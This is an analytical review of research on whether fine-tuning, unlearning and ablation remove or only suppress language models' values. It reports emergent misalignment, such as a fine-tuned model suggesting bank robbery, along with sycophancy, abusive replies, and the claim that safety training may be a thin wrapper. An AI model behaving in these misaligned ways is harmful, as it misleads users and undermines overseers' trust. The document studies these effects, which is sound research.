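Fine-tuning can also bring out bad behaviour that a model did not show before. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning on code with hidden security flaws, which they called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced it with insecure code and with bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They asked each model 44 questions and counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

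The misalignment was easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took the model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, or 140 examples, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, a single ambiguous case. The paper gives the number of examples as 120 in one place and 200 in another. When the model was instead fine-tuned on correct health advice for the same number of steps, 0.5% of its answers were misaligned.

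A couple of hundred samples of secure code can't teach a model how to answer questions about money, power or loneliness, so most of the decent conduct that came back must have been suppressed and still in the weights. The same reasoning applies to Łucki and colleagues' experiment, in which five examples restored hundreds of biology answers.

It is less clear whether realignment removed the misbehaviour. On a broader set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour declined, but some had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model realigned on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one realigned on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that data from the original domain does more to undo the training that caused the problem, while unrelated data mainly suppresses its wider effects.

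The activations also suggest suppression. Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many separate features, on text from GPT-4o's pretraining. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", responds most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters and was more active in all the misaligned models they examined. Amplifying it made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and damping it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Narrow fine-tuning therefore seems to strengthen something the model learned in pretraining, and realignment could weaken it again without removing it. A low misalignment score doesn't rule this out, because when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, the feature was already substantially more active while the score was still zero.

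Wang and colleagues also studied how misalignment arises in a version of GPT-4o without safety training. It gave misaligned answers 7% of the time before fine-tuning on bad data, and supervised fine-tuning on that data misaligned it about as much as it did the safety-trained version. Running the realignment test on this model too would show whether the good behaviour that returns depends on safety training or comes from pretraining.

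### Repeated cycles and the length of answers

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) question whether rapid realignment is robust in *An Emergent Mirage*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,000 personal finance questions, each with a risky answer and a safe one. Some runs trained on risky, then safe, then risky answers, and others started with safe ones. At intervals, they sampled 50 replies to each of eight harmless questions and had another language model grade the replies.

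Rao and colleagues found that models realigned much more slowly when the safe and risky answers were matched in length. Risky training could then misalign the realigned models again, and they went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. In earlier runs, where the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, about 40 safe examples sharply reduced the misalignment. That was even faster than in Wang and colleagues' experiment, and in one set-up the model stayed aligned even when risky training resumed.

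It is uncertain why length mattered. Longer answers contain more tokens, so each example trains the model more. Long answers may also have taught the model a careful, expansive style that carried over to the test questions.

Rao and colleagues' result doesn't overturn Wang and colleagues' result, because it comes from one different model and mostly from one kind of advice, though Rao and colleagues saw similar trends with medical advice. But it means that the number of examples is a poor measure of how quickly good behaviour returns unless the good and bad examples are similar in length.

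The cycles also don't show whether misalignment was still present in the realigned model. Training on risky advice could misalign the original model too, so misaligning it a second time is weak evidence that any misalignment remained. Comparing how many steps each round of risky training needs would be more informative. If later rounds need fewer steps than the first, some effect of the first round remained in the weights, but if they need just as many, realignment probably undid it. Internal measurements don't settle the question either, because Rao and colleagues found that changes in the direction of the fine-tuned weights during training did not reliably coincide with changes in behaviour.

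As Rao and colleagues summarise it, Ji and colleagues (2025) argue that alignment is elastic, meaning that models tend to revert towards the behaviour they learned in pretraining, and that this pull varies with the size of the model and of the data. That would help explain why even harmless medical text weakens refusal, which models learn late and from comparatively little data. The theory fits emergent misalignment less well, because pretraining text is full of both decent people and villains, and a pull towards it doesn't determine which of them a model will imitate. In Rao and colleagues' length-matched runs, the model moved in whichever direction the latest training pushed it.

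### Unlearning abuse and flattery

Unlearning can target tendencies directly. Sondej and colleagues tested RepSelect, their selective editing method, on abuse (harmful replies about animals) and sycophancy (flattery and automatic agreement with the user). They paired each bad example with a benign one that had the same prompt or context, so that unlearning would target the behaviour rather than the subject matter.

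Chat models seldom show these tendencies unprompted, which makes the tendencies hard to target. Sondej and colleagues therefore trained a temporary adapter on the bad examples to bring the tendency out, calculated the edit with the adapter switched on, and discarded the adapter. Without this step, RepSelect lost between 14% and 66% of its effect on the two tendencies and on facts about real people. It lost nothing on hazardous biology and computer security, where the original models gave the answers readily. This suggests that the developers' training had suppressed the tendencies rather than removed them, although a pass through a few hundred bad examples may also have taught the models some of the behaviour.

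The effect of RepSelect's edits lasted less well for abuse than for biology. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average probability per token of held-out abusive replies rose from 0.128 after unlearning to 0.178 after ten passes of fine-tuning on other abusive replies. Sondej and colleagues report that a 13% reduction per token remained on this dataset. If that figure applies to this model, the starting probability was about 0.205, and relearning reversed about two-thirds of the reduction. In Qwen3.5-9B, the probability doubled from 0.090 to 0.183. Older methods initially reduced abuse about as much as RepSelect, but relearning completely reversed their effect. For sycophancy, RepSelect's lasting reduction was at least four times that of the best older method in all three models tested.

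Sondej and colleagues point out that a small reduction in each token's probability compounds over a whole reply. Over 50 tokens, $0.87^{50} \approx 0.001$, so the reply becomes about a thousand times less likely. This calculation applies to the replies in the test set, but a model can condone cruelty in many other words, whose probability may not have fallen as far. Counting the abusive replies the model writes would measure the tendency more directly.

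RepSelect did much better against examples in the prompt. With five abusive exchanges placed before the question, the probability of an abusive reply was 0.013 in the edited Llama model and 0.200 in the original. Gradient difference, an older method, did nearly as well, at 0.020. Sondej and colleagues tuned every method separately for this test, so the edited models are not the same ones as in the fine-tuning results.

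The fine-tuning attack on abuse used 371 abusive replies, which might be enough to teach abuse to a model that never had the tendency. Complete recovery after the older methods is therefore weak evidence that those methods had only suppressed the tendency. A comparison model that never had these tendencies would be hard to build, because cruelty and flattery appear in so much ordinary writing that filtering them out would remove a large part of the training data.

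### Moral judgement

Two studies tested whether an intervention can impair moral judgement while sparing other abilities. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, worked with 14 open models of 1 to 14 billion weights. They wrote pairs of short phrases that differ by a few tokens, with one version better than the other, and measured which version the model's next word favoured. One moral pair contrasts comforting a crying child with mocking them. Other pairs concern prudence, manners, taste or evidence, and one of these contrasts verifying a surprising statistic before citing it with simply trusting it. Five annotators rated the pairs without knowing the intended categories, and 227 pairs passed.

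Using a separate set of moral pairs, Liga and colleagues had already picked out ten attention heads in each model that affected moral verdicts. To measure a head's effect on a new pair, they copied its output from the better version into the worse one and recorded the change in the model's answer. If $e_{ih}$ is the effect of head $h$ on pair $i$, the head's share is

$$\text{share}_{ih} = \frac{|e_{ih}|}{\sum_{h'}|e_{ih'}|},$$

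so the shares of all the heads add up to 1 for each pair. When the prompt contained the word "morally", the ten heads had the same share on moral pairs as on pairs about the other standards (a ratio of 1.00, with a confidence interval of 0.92 to 1.07). Without the word, the ratio was 0.90.

Disabling the ten heads gave a similar result. It removed a fifth to a quarter of the models' preference for the better version, as much for the other standards as for morality. On ETHICS, a benchmark of moral scenarios, it removed 37% to 39% of the difference between the models' responses to acceptable and unacceptable scenarios, while disabling ten random heads removed 1% to 3%. The heads therefore contribute to moral judgement but are not specific to it. These figures may understate how much the models normally rely on the heads, since other components may compensate through self-repair.

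The heads would have looked specific to morality under a weaker control. In Llama 3.2 1B, 442 of the 512 heads had a significantly larger effect on moral pairs than on neutral descriptions, but most of that gap came from differences between the two sets of prompts that affected nearly every head. Sparse autoencoder features were even more misleading. In one layer, the features that separated moral from neutral prompts had an average activation of 0.150 on moral prompts, which fell to 0.007 when Liga and colleagues changed the final word from "morally" to "typically". Disabling those features would mostly disable a response to one word.

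The models did hold some specifically moral information. Liga and colleagues removed a direction associated with moral words from eight of them. In seven, this weakened moral verdicts by 2% to 11% and the other verdicts less or not at all, so the difference was real but small.

*Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) compared models' moral judgements with their judgements of grammar and price. Models rated sentences about good and bad deeds that varied in the number of grammatical mistakes or in the cost of the objects mentioned. The correlation between morality and grammar ratings was 0.05 for people and 0.46 for Qwen2.5 7B. On a scale from −10 to 10, this model gave a grammatically perfect sentence about abandoning one's children −3.77 for grammar, and a sentence about paying for clean water in poor villages 9.29.

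Cho and colleagues then found a direction for morality in the model's activations and interfered with it, one layer at a time. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B, this lowered the correlation between the model's moral ratings and human ones from 0.92 to 0.68. The correlation for price ratings rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55, and grammar ratings improved too. Ratings of unrelated qualities, such as the size of animals, showed no consistent change. Moral information had apparently been distorting the model's ratings of price and grammar.

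This intervention was stronger than ordinary directional ablation. Removing the direction once gave unreliable results, so Cho and colleagues subtracted it twice:

$$h' = h - 2\,(r\cdot h)\,r.$$

The component along $r$ keeps its size but changes sign, so good deeds now produce the signal for bad ones. If the model's moral ratings had depended only on that signal, their correlation with human ratings would have turned negative. The correlation stayed at 0.68, so either most of the information behind the ratings must have come from outside that component, or later layers must have rebuilt it.

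The two studies' results are compatible. Liga and colleagues compared moral judgement mainly with other judgements of conduct, which seem to use the same heads, while Cho and colleagues compared it with grammar and price, which a model can judge better without moral information. Cho and colleagues found the same overlap between kinds of value in base models as in instruction-tuned ones, so the overlap probably arises in pretraining. Both studies test selectivity, so their results show what else changes when moral judgement suffers, but not whether further training would restore it.

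### Which experiments tested recovery?

The studies differ in whether they tried to bring a disposition back and whether they had a comparison model without it.

| Study | Disposition | What the experiment tested | Model without the disposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Refusal | Whether recognition of harm survives | None |
| Jungseob Lee and colleagues | Refusal | Whether recognition of harm survives | Base models, for recognition only |
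| Chhabra and colleagues | Refusal | Recovery through a weight edit | None |
| Wang and colleagues | Decent conduct | Recovery through fine-tuning | GPT-4o without safety training, for the onset of misalignment only |
| Rao and colleagues | Decent conduct | Recovery over repeated cycles | None |
| Sondej and colleagues | Abuse, sycophancy | Recovery through fine-tuning and prompts | None |
| Liga and colleagues | Moral judgement | Selectivity | None |
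| Cho and colleagues | Moral judgement | Selectivity | None |

Unlike Shilov and colleagues' work on biology, none of these experiments ran the same recovery test on a model that never had the disposition. Refusal would be a good place to start, because developers have released the base versions of many chat models. Researchers could take a chat model that has lost its refusals and its base version, and briefly train both on the same ordinary helpful conversations without refusals. If only the chat model began refusing harmful requests again, the training could not have taught it to refuse, so the disposition must have survived in its weights.

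## What can a reversible deficit show about separate components?

Neurologists have inferred the separate parts of the mind from brain damage since Broca and Wernicke, and many of the deficits they reason from are temporary. Patients recover, drugs wear off, and researchers can now silence part of an animal's brain for a few minutes. A temporary deficit can still show that a behaviour depends on a part of the brain, but it is much weaker evidence about whether two abilities use the same stored information.

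### Why two opposite deficits count for more than one

A single dissociation may mean only that the impaired task is harder, so any damage harms it first. Psychologists therefore look for a double dissociation. Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* credits Hans-Lukas Teuber, writing in 1955, with inferring separate modules from a double dissociation. A module here is a component that serves one function.

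In a well-known example from reading, patient KT read every regular word and every invented word correctly but only 47% of irregular words. Patient WB read 90% of real words but could not read even the simplest invented ones. A general loss of reading ability might explain either pattern alone, but not both. Many psychologists concluded that people have one route that looks up whole words and another that applies spelling rules.

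Two patients with opposite patterns are not always enough, however. Suppose that both tasks draw on one resource $r$, such as the number of working neurons, and that the scores $P_1(r)$ and $P_2(r)$ never fall as $r$ grows. If patient A has more of the resource left than patient B, then

$$P_1(r_A) \ge P_1(r_B) \quad\text{and}\quad P_2(r_A) \ge P_2(r_B).$$

Two copies of a model, A and B, could differ only in the amount of damage. A might score 60 on task 1 and 90 on task 2, while B scores 40 and 10. A then does better at task 2 than at task 1, and B does better at task 1 than at task 2. This can happen when both tasks depend on a single resource, if performance on task 2 withstands light damage and then collapses while performance on task 1 declines steadily. Neuropsychologists call this a resource artefact. A single resource cannot make B beat A at task 1 while A beats B at task 2, so that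 pattern needs at least two quantities that damage can change separately.

Those two quantities need not be modules. According to Bullinaria, Tim Shallice's 1988 book *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure* lists several systems without modules that can produce double dissociations when damaged. One is a topographic map, in which neighbouring neurons handle neighbouring parts of, for example, the visual field. Damage to opposite edges of the map would harm vision on opposite sides, although the whole map does a single job.

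### One network with two opposite deficits

In the same book, Shallice saw no sign yet that two lesions within one properly distributed network could produce a strong double dissociation. Five years later he helped build a network that produced something very like one. *Deep dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1993) modelled a reading disorder in which patients make errors such as reading "river" as "ocean". These patients usually read concrete words such as "table" better than abstract ones such as "justice", but Elizabeth Warrington had described one patient, CAV, who read abstract words better.

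Plaut and Shallice's network converts a word's letters into a set of features that stand for its meaning, and the meaning into a pronunciation. They trained it on 20 concrete and 20 abstract words, in pairs with similar spellings such as "tart" and "tact". A direct pathway runs from the letters through ten intermediate units to the meaning units. Ten clean-up units form a loop with the meaning units, and the loop pulls a rough pattern towards the nearest meaning the network has learned. Concrete words had more features than abstract words, but the network had no units reserved for either kind.

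They then damaged the connections at five places in the part that maps letters to meaning, with 50 random lesions for each place and severity. These are some of the results, in per cent of words read correctly:

| Damaged connections | Severity of lesion | Concrete words | Abstract words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters to intermediate units | 0.20 | 52.7 | 25.4 |
| Intermediate units to meaning | 0.10 | 54.8 | 26.6 |
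| Meaning to clean-up units | 0.20 | 78.9 | 78.8 |
| Meaning to clean-up units | 0.70 | 28.4 | 42.7 |
| Clean-up units to meaning | 0.70 | 12.2 | 21.6 |

Damage to the direct pathway impaired abstract words more, which is the usual pattern, and severe damage to the clean-up loop impaired concrete words more, as in CAV. Abstract words have few features, so they engage the loop only weakly and have to rely on the direct pathway. In the intact network, the clean-up units took values close to 0 or 1 for concrete words but stayed near 0.5 for abstract ones. The loop can therefore compensate for a damaged direct pathway when the word is concrete, but concrete words also depend more on the loop. A resource artefact can't explain this result, because the lesion in the first row of the table left concrete words better off and abstract words worse off than the lesion in the fourth row did.

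Plaut returned to the simulation in *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995), arguing that the network has no separable components and that its specialisation does not follow from its structure in the obvious way that modular theories assume. He also found that individual lesions of equal size varied so much in their effects that damage to either pathway could produce either deficit. One patient with an unusual pattern is therefore weak evidence for separate components, because the pattern may reflect which connections the damage happened to hit.

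Bullinaria thinks the disagreement with Plaut is mostly about terms. He and Nick Chater had argued in 1995 that a large network with no specialised parts produces only single dissociations, in which regular items survive damage better than exceptions. Training on "dint" improves a network's reading of "tint", while training on "pint" makes it worse. The network therefore learns regular words sooner and more firmly, and it takes more damage to lose them. In very small networks a single unit can act as a module, which accounts for some early reports to the contrary. Plaut and Shallice's network, by contrast, has two pathways with somewhat different jobs, which they lesioned separately.

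The network's two pathways are distinct parts, but neither is dedicated to concrete words or to abstract ones. A researcher who knew only about the two deficits would probably have inferred a separate component for each kind of word. Bullinaria also accepts that damage spread throughout a network without modules can produce a strong double dissociation between common irregular words and rare regular ones. *Commentary on Thomas* points to similar alternative accounts of the double dissociation between regular and exceptional past tenses.

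Chater concludes that double dissociation cannot serve as a general rule for discovering modules. But he adds that even a single dissociation is powerful evidence when whole classes of model can't reproduce it. For instance, WB's failure with invented words is hard to explain with some network models of reading. On this view, a dissociation is most useful for ruling out theories that specify how the system works and how damage would affect it.

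### Is the knowledge gone, or only the access to it?

In the late 1970s, Warrington and Shallice studied whether patients who no longer understood a word had lost the knowledge or still had it but couldn't reach it. The same question applies to language models after ablation or unlearning. They and later researchers proposed several signs for telling the two apart. If the knowledge is gone, the patient should fail on the same words every time, do worse on rare words than common ones, and lose details before general categories, so that a canary is still a bird but no longer yellow. If access is the problem, failures should vary from one test to the next, and a related hint or a longer pause between questions should help.

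Consistency is the easiest of these signs to quantify. Suppose that a patient understands 50 of 100 words on Monday and 50 on Tuesday. If 50 words have gone and the others are intact, the two days' results agree on all 100 words. If every attempt has an even chance of succeeding, they should agree on about

$$100 \times (0.5^2 + 0.5^2) = 50.$$

Critics, including Brenda Rapp and Alfonso Caramazza, objected that the criteria did not follow from any worked-out theory of storage or access, and that patients can meet some of them and fail others. A fault in access may block the same words every day. A damaged memory may be just strong enough to produce the right answer on some days, which would look like a fault in access.

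Neural networks add another difficulty because the same connections store knowledge and retrieve it. In Plaut and Shallice's network, the clean-up connections encode what the network learned about its words' meanings and also refine a rough first guess at a word's meaning, so cutting some of them damages storage and access together. The consistency criterion is useless for a language model that always picks its most probable next token, because such a model repeats its reply to a question every time, whether unlearning has suppressed the answer or removed it. Hints do carry over to language models, since optimised prompts and steering can draw out answers that a plain question does not.

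Deep dyslexia shows how a problem of access can mislead researchers into inferring separate components. Patients often can't read a word aloud but can tell it from a plausible made-up word. Plaut and Shallice cite a review in which this ability was "surprisingly good" in 9 of the 11 patients with relevant data. Reading aloud and recognising words therefore dissociate, but both may still draw on the same knowledge of words, with the damage blocking only its use in speech.

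### What relearning adds

Testing a damaged network by retraining it goes back at least to Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski's work in 1986. Their network, as Plaut and Shallice describe it, linked 20 three-letter words to 30 features of meaning through 20 intermediate units. Removing any one of these units made only 1.4% of the network's responses wrong, because each unit contributed a little to many words. Hinton and Sejnowski also found that a damaged network relearned faster than it had first learned, and that practising some words improved others it had not practised.

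A single linear unit shows why this can happen. Let $w$ be weights that give the right output $w\cdot x$ for every input $x$, and suppose that damage adds random noise $n$ to them. The error on an item is then $n\cdot x$. Retraining by gradient descent on some of the items changes the weights only along the directions those items use, and it removes all the noise along those directions. For an item that the unit did not practise, the expected squared error changes as follows:

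$$\sigma^2\|x\|^2 \;\rightarrow\; \sigma^2\|x_\perp\|^2,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in each weight and $x_\perp$ is the part of $x$ that has nothing in common with the practised items. If half of the squared length of $x$ lies along shared directions, half of the expected squared error disappears. The practised items don't contain the missing answer. They only help to clear away the noise that obscured it.

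Deeb and Roger's test on held-out facts works on the same principle. The formula also suggests that relearning could help identify components. If practising one ability revives another, the two must share something, but if it doesn't, that shows very little.

*Relearning after Damage in Connectionist Networks* (Plaut, 1996) applied relearning to the rehabilitation of patients. A related paper, *Connectionist modeling of relearning and generalization in acquired dyslexic patients*, reports that the location of the lesion affected how much the network relearned and how far the relearning spread to unpractised words. Practising words with meanings unusual for their category helped unpractised words more than practising typical ones did. That fits the linear example, since unusual words probably cover more of the directions in which words of a category differ. However, these networks are tiny,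 and their designers chose the features of meaning by hand.

Recovery can also create or distort the dissociations that researchers later find. Psychologists often test a patient some time after the injury, so the results reflect both the damage and what the rest of the brain has since learned to do. In *Exploring the impact of plasticity-related recovery after brain damage*, Welbourne and Lambon Ralph retrained a damaged model of reading to see whether changes during recovery help explain the patterns seen in patients.

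### Memories that amnesic mice could not recall

Researchers can sometimes find out whether a mouse still stores a lost memory, which they can't do for most patients. Ryan's *Where is the engram* describes a 2015 experiment in which he and his colleagues labelled the brain cells that were active while a mouse formed a memory, so that light could switch those cells on later. They gave the mice shocks in a particular chamber. Immediately afterwards, they gave some of the mice a drug that blocks the making of new proteins, which the brain needs to stabilise a memory.

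The next day, the drugged mice froze much less than untreated mice when they returned to the chamber. A day later, the researchers put all the mice in a different chamber and activated the labelled cells with light, and the drugged mice froze as much as the untreated ones. When the drugged mice returned to the original chamber on the third day, they were still amnesic, so the light had brought out the memory without restoring their ordinary access to it.

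The controls make this convincing. Mice that had explored the chamber without shocks did not freeze when the light came on, so the light wasn't frightening in itself. In other mice, the researchers blocked a region downstream of the labelled cells during the shocks so that a normal memory never formed, and shining light on the labelled cells later produced no recall. This control is close to the oracle model in unlearning experiments. In another experiment, the drug made the memory of a harmless chamber inaccessible, and the researchers used the light to pair that memory with shocks. The mice later froze in that chamber and not in another, so the cells had kept information about a particular place, not just a general capacity for fear.

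The drugged cells lacked the stronger synapses and extra dendritic spines (small outgrowths that receive signals) of normal memory cells, but they had kept their preferential connections to memory cells in the next region. Ryan proposes that synaptic strength controls how accessible a memory is, while the information remains in the pattern of connections. Roy, Muralidhar and colleagues call such traces silent in *Silent memory engrams as the basis for retrograde amnesia* (2018).

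Ryan thinks that many cases of amnesia after strokes and injuries, and in Alzheimer's disease, are also failures of access. The mouse experiment supports this only weakly, because the drug left the relevant cells alive, whereas strokes and Alzheimer's disease destroy neurons. Stimulation cannot bring back what only dead cells held. The experiment is still strong evidence that the drug suppressed the mice's memory rather than removing it, because the light taught them nothing about the chamber. In this respect, it is closer to Xiang and colleagues' steering of an unlearned language model than to retraining.

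### Temporary silencing against permanent damage

Reversibility is useful to neuroscientists because temporary silencing lets them compare an animal with itself before and after, and leaves the brain little time to learn another way of doing the task. *Vocal Experimentation in the Juvenile Songbird Requires a Basal Ganglia Circuit* relies on drugs injected into small areas of young zebra finches' brains, and "Requires" in its title is a causal claim based on those injections.

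Permanent damage can hide a component's role. *Methods matter*, a guide to temporary and permanent lesions, gives the example of two brain areas that can each trigger rapid eye movements. Destroying either one causes only a passing deficit, while destroying both causes a lasting one. A researcher who destroyed one and tested the animal weeks later might conclude that it had no role in moving the eyes. Similarly, backup heads in GPT-2 small hide the loss of the name mover heads until researchers ablate both sets.

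But temporary silencing can make a part look more important than it is. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Rats can still do this 5 to 10 days after losing the motor cortex. When the researchers silenced a small part of the motor cortex with a drug, the five rats they tested did very badly. One of them failed even at the lowest dose, but after permanent damage to the same area it performed as well as before. Stimulating the area with light also disrupted the skill.

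They found the same conflict in zebra finches. Birds with permanent damage to an area called Nif sang almost normally when they resumed singing two days later. Temporarily silencing Nif with a drug made songs resemble the babble of young birds. Injecting the same dose less than a millimetre above Nif had no effect. That site is closer to HVC, the area that controls the timing of song, so the disruption wasn't caused by the drug spreading to HVC.

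To find the cause, Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif on one side of the brain while recording from HVC. In the four birds that lost more than 80% of Nif on that side, HVC's activity dropped at once and some of the first songs afterwards were badly degraded. Spontaneous activity in HVC then recovered over several hours, and the songs had returned to their old form by the next day or so, without the birds needing to practise. In a simulation, a chain of neurons that lost its excitatory input stopped partway through a song. It ran to the end again after each neuron adjusted its own firing threshold. Otchy and colleagues say that other mechanisms may also be at work.

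HVC, then, could produce the song without Nif, but its function was disrupted when Nif's input stopped suddenly. Otchy and colleagues call an area like Nif permissive, because the behaviour needs its activity at that moment but not any information from it. An instructive area supplies information or computation that the animal can't get elsewhere. Reardon (2015) reports in *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* that Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of controlling neurons with light, was not surprised that temporary and permanent interventions had different effects, because the brain operates on several time scales.

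Recovery after permanent damage does not always show that an area was merely permissive, because another area may have taken over, as *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* points out. A behavior can also recover without the brain returning to its earlier state. *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* describes adult songbirds in which researchers permanently muted many of the inhibitory neurons in HVC. The birds' songs were severely disrupted for 30 to 90 days and then returned nearly to normal, but some of HVC's activity remained abnormal.

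A language model's weights stay fixed between questions, so it has no equivalent of HVC's overnight recovery. Testing an ablated model is always like testing an animal minutes after the injection. Briefly training the ablated model on text that is unrelated to the lost ability and gives no practice in it would be closer to what happens in the birds. If the ability returned, the ablated component had probably been permissive for it, although another component might have had the information all along. The comparison with brains is limited, since Roll and colleagues found that lesioned language models show the symptoms of aphasia in proportions largely unlike those of human patients.

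In networks generally, a reversible deficit is enough to show that one ability can operate while the machinery for another is out of action, provided that the researcher has ruled out damage to parts downstream. It doesn't establish that the first ability works without information stored for the second, because that information may still be there and the spared ability may still be using it.

A complete, reversible double dissociation can occur even when two functions rely on the same stored information. For example, an archive may have one set of files but separate doors for the public and staff. Locking the public door stops visitors from reading the files but does not affect staff, locking the staff door does the opposite, and either door can be unlocked again. To find out whether staff could work without the files the public reads, someone would have to remove those files and check that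 no copies were left.

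## How far does recoverability weaken the claim that knowing values and acting on them are separate?

To show that a language model's value knowledge and its value-driven behaviour are separate, a researcher would look for two interventions. One abolishes the behaviour and spares the knowledge, so that the model still judges that deceiving a customer is wrong but deceives customers anyway. The other abolishes the knowledge and spares the behaviour, so that the model can't tell deception from fair selling when asked but still deals honestly. Call these a conduct lesion and a knowledge lesion, whether the researcher makes them by fine-tuning, unlearning or ablation. The inference has three steps:

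1. A conduct lesion is possible, so value knowledge can exist without value-driven behaviour.
2. A knowledge lesion is possible, so value-driven behaviour can exist without value knowledge.
3. Therefore the two rest on separable parts of the model.

No published experiment seems to have separately removed a model's knowledge of human values and its tendency to act on them. The closest claim is about refusal. *Knowing without Acting* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports a "causal double dissociation" between recognising harm and refusing, but its intervention on recognition makes models read ambiguous requests as harmful and doesn't remove any knowledge. In two of the three models, over 93% of those readings ended in a refusal, as one would expect if recognising harm drives refusal.

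Writers on AI safety have long distinguished a system that can work out what people want from one that cares about it. Their worry that a system could do the first without the second depends only on the conduct lesion, which impairs conduct but leaves knowledge of values intact. The knowledge lesion, which does the reverse, supports the stronger claim that good conduct doesn't draw on an understanding of values at all.

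### Why a knowledge lesion has to remove the knowledge

The following argument is a reconstruction, and no published source seems to set it out. Let $K$ be 1 if the weights hold the value knowledge and 0 if they don't. Let $D$ be 1 if they hold the disposition, meaning whatever makes the model act on values when nobody asks about them, and let $P$ be 1 if the model can put its knowledge into answers. $R$ is 1 if the model answers questions about values correctly, and $B$ is 1 if it behaves well. If behaviour depends on knowledge, then

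$$R = K P, \qquad B = K D.$$

If behaviour is separate from knowledge, then

$$R = K P, \qquad B = D.$$

After a conduct lesion, $R = 1$ and $B = 0$. The correct answers mean that $K = 1$, so $D$ must be 0 on either hypothesis. A conduct lesion therefore doesn't distinguish between the hypotheses, even if it is permanent. It does rule out that knowledge alone is enough for good behaviour ($B = K$).

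After a knowledge lesion, the model can't report the knowledge ($R = 0$), but the behaviour continues ($B = 1$). If the behaviour depends on the knowledge, the knowledge must still be in the weights ($K = 1$), and the model can't report it because of a fault in $P$. Suppression is therefore compatible with both dependence and separateness. Only removal ($K = 0$) contradicts dependence, because the behaviour then continues without the knowledge.

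Knowledge comes in degrees, which makes a knowledge lesion even harder to interpret. A model may need only a crude understanding of deception to deal honestly with customers, while a test full of borderline cases requires a detailed one. A partial lesion could then ruin the model's test score but leave its honest behavior intact, even though both relied on the same knowledge.

A language model can show a double dissociation between reporting a piece of information and using it. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) gives Qwen2.5-3B a prompt that fixes a colour, and the model must either name the colour or apply a rule whose outcome depends on it. Intervening on one set of directions in the model's activations completely changed the colour it named but left the rule's outcome unchanged, and intervening on another set did the reverse. Both abilities still depended on the same colour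 from the same prompt.

If someone did this with the wrongness of deception instead of a colour, the model might endorse lying and still act honestly. It would seem to be acting without knowing that deception is wrong, but it would be using the original information by another route. The analogy is imperfect because the colour comes from the prompt, not the weights.

Existing attempts to disable moral judgement also fall short of removing it. Disabling the ten attention heads that Liga and colleagues identified left more than 60% of the models' response to the difference between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios. After Cho and colleagues reversed a moral direction, the models' moral ratings still correlated with people's at 0.68. Xu and colleagues found that when researchers have explicitly tried to make models unlearn a subject, the knowledge has often come back.

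Some models seem to behave well without knowing why. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026), which audits models that handle both images and text, scores each reply to an explicitly harmful request separately for whether it shows awareness of the specific hazard and whether it refuses. A refusal that shows no awareness counts as "blind", and only refusals that show it count as genuinely safe. This is a sensible way to catch a damaged model that refuses by reflex, but it is poor evidence of a knowledge lesion because the judge sees only the reply. A model that recognised the hazard but wrote a curt generic refusal would also score as blind.

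### What the quick return of behaviour shows

A conduct lesion has a different weakness. The disposition may survive while something prevents it from showing. Adding a factor $E$, which is 1 when nothing stands in the way, gives

$$B = K D E.$$

A model that answers correctly but behaves badly may have lost the disposition ($D$) or only its expression ($E$). If a little unrelated training restores the behaviour, the model more likely lost only $E$. In that case the model still knows one thing and does another, but it is no longer an example of knowledge without the disposition.

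In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) write that fine-tuning might make a capability disappear by covering it with a thin transformation, which they call a wrapper, by deleting it, or by strengthening another capability that takes its place. They tested this on small networks whose abilities they controlled. In one set-up, a network that counted one symbol had to learn to count another, and in the training data the two counts always differed by the same amount. The network could solve the new task by keeping its old count and adding a constant. Fine-tuning mostly produced wrappers of this kind, and a few steps of further training revived the old ability.

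If a conduct lesion only puts a wrapper over decent conduct, the lesion is superficial. But Jain and colleagues also warn that a model's safety training may itself be a wrapper, which fine-tuning on an unrelated task could strip off. In that case the lesion would remove the disposition, which was only ever a thin layer. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*, a post on the AI and rationality forum LessWrong, takes a similar view of GPT-4o. It argues that after narrow fine-tuning the model loses its inhibitions and drifts back towards the plain text predictor that OpenAI started from, rather than turning evil.

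These accounts make opposite claims about what happened to the disposition, and quick recovery fits both. A little training could restore good conduct either by removing a wrapper that hid it or, if good conduct was itself the wrapper, by putting it back.

### Patients who know what is right

Brain damage sometimes permanently impairs conduct. People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the front of the brain, often keep their intelligence and answer moral questions as others do, yet fail to act accordingly. In *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?* (2003), the philosopher Adina Roskies took these patients as evidence against motive internalism, the thesis that moral beliefs are intrinsically motivating.

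Michael Cholbi objects that patients with ventromedial frontal damage may not hold the moral beliefs they profess, since a person who believed them would behave differently. He suggests that they reason only hypothetically. Roskies (2006), in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs*, replies that hypothetical reasoning can't explain their answers. Someone who accepts only that selling people is wrong *if* enslaving them is wrong can't say whether selling people is wrong, but the patients say it is. She also argues that inferring a lack of belief from a lack of motivation assumes the thesis under dispute. *Defending internalists from acquired sociopaths* (2017) sides with the internalists against her.

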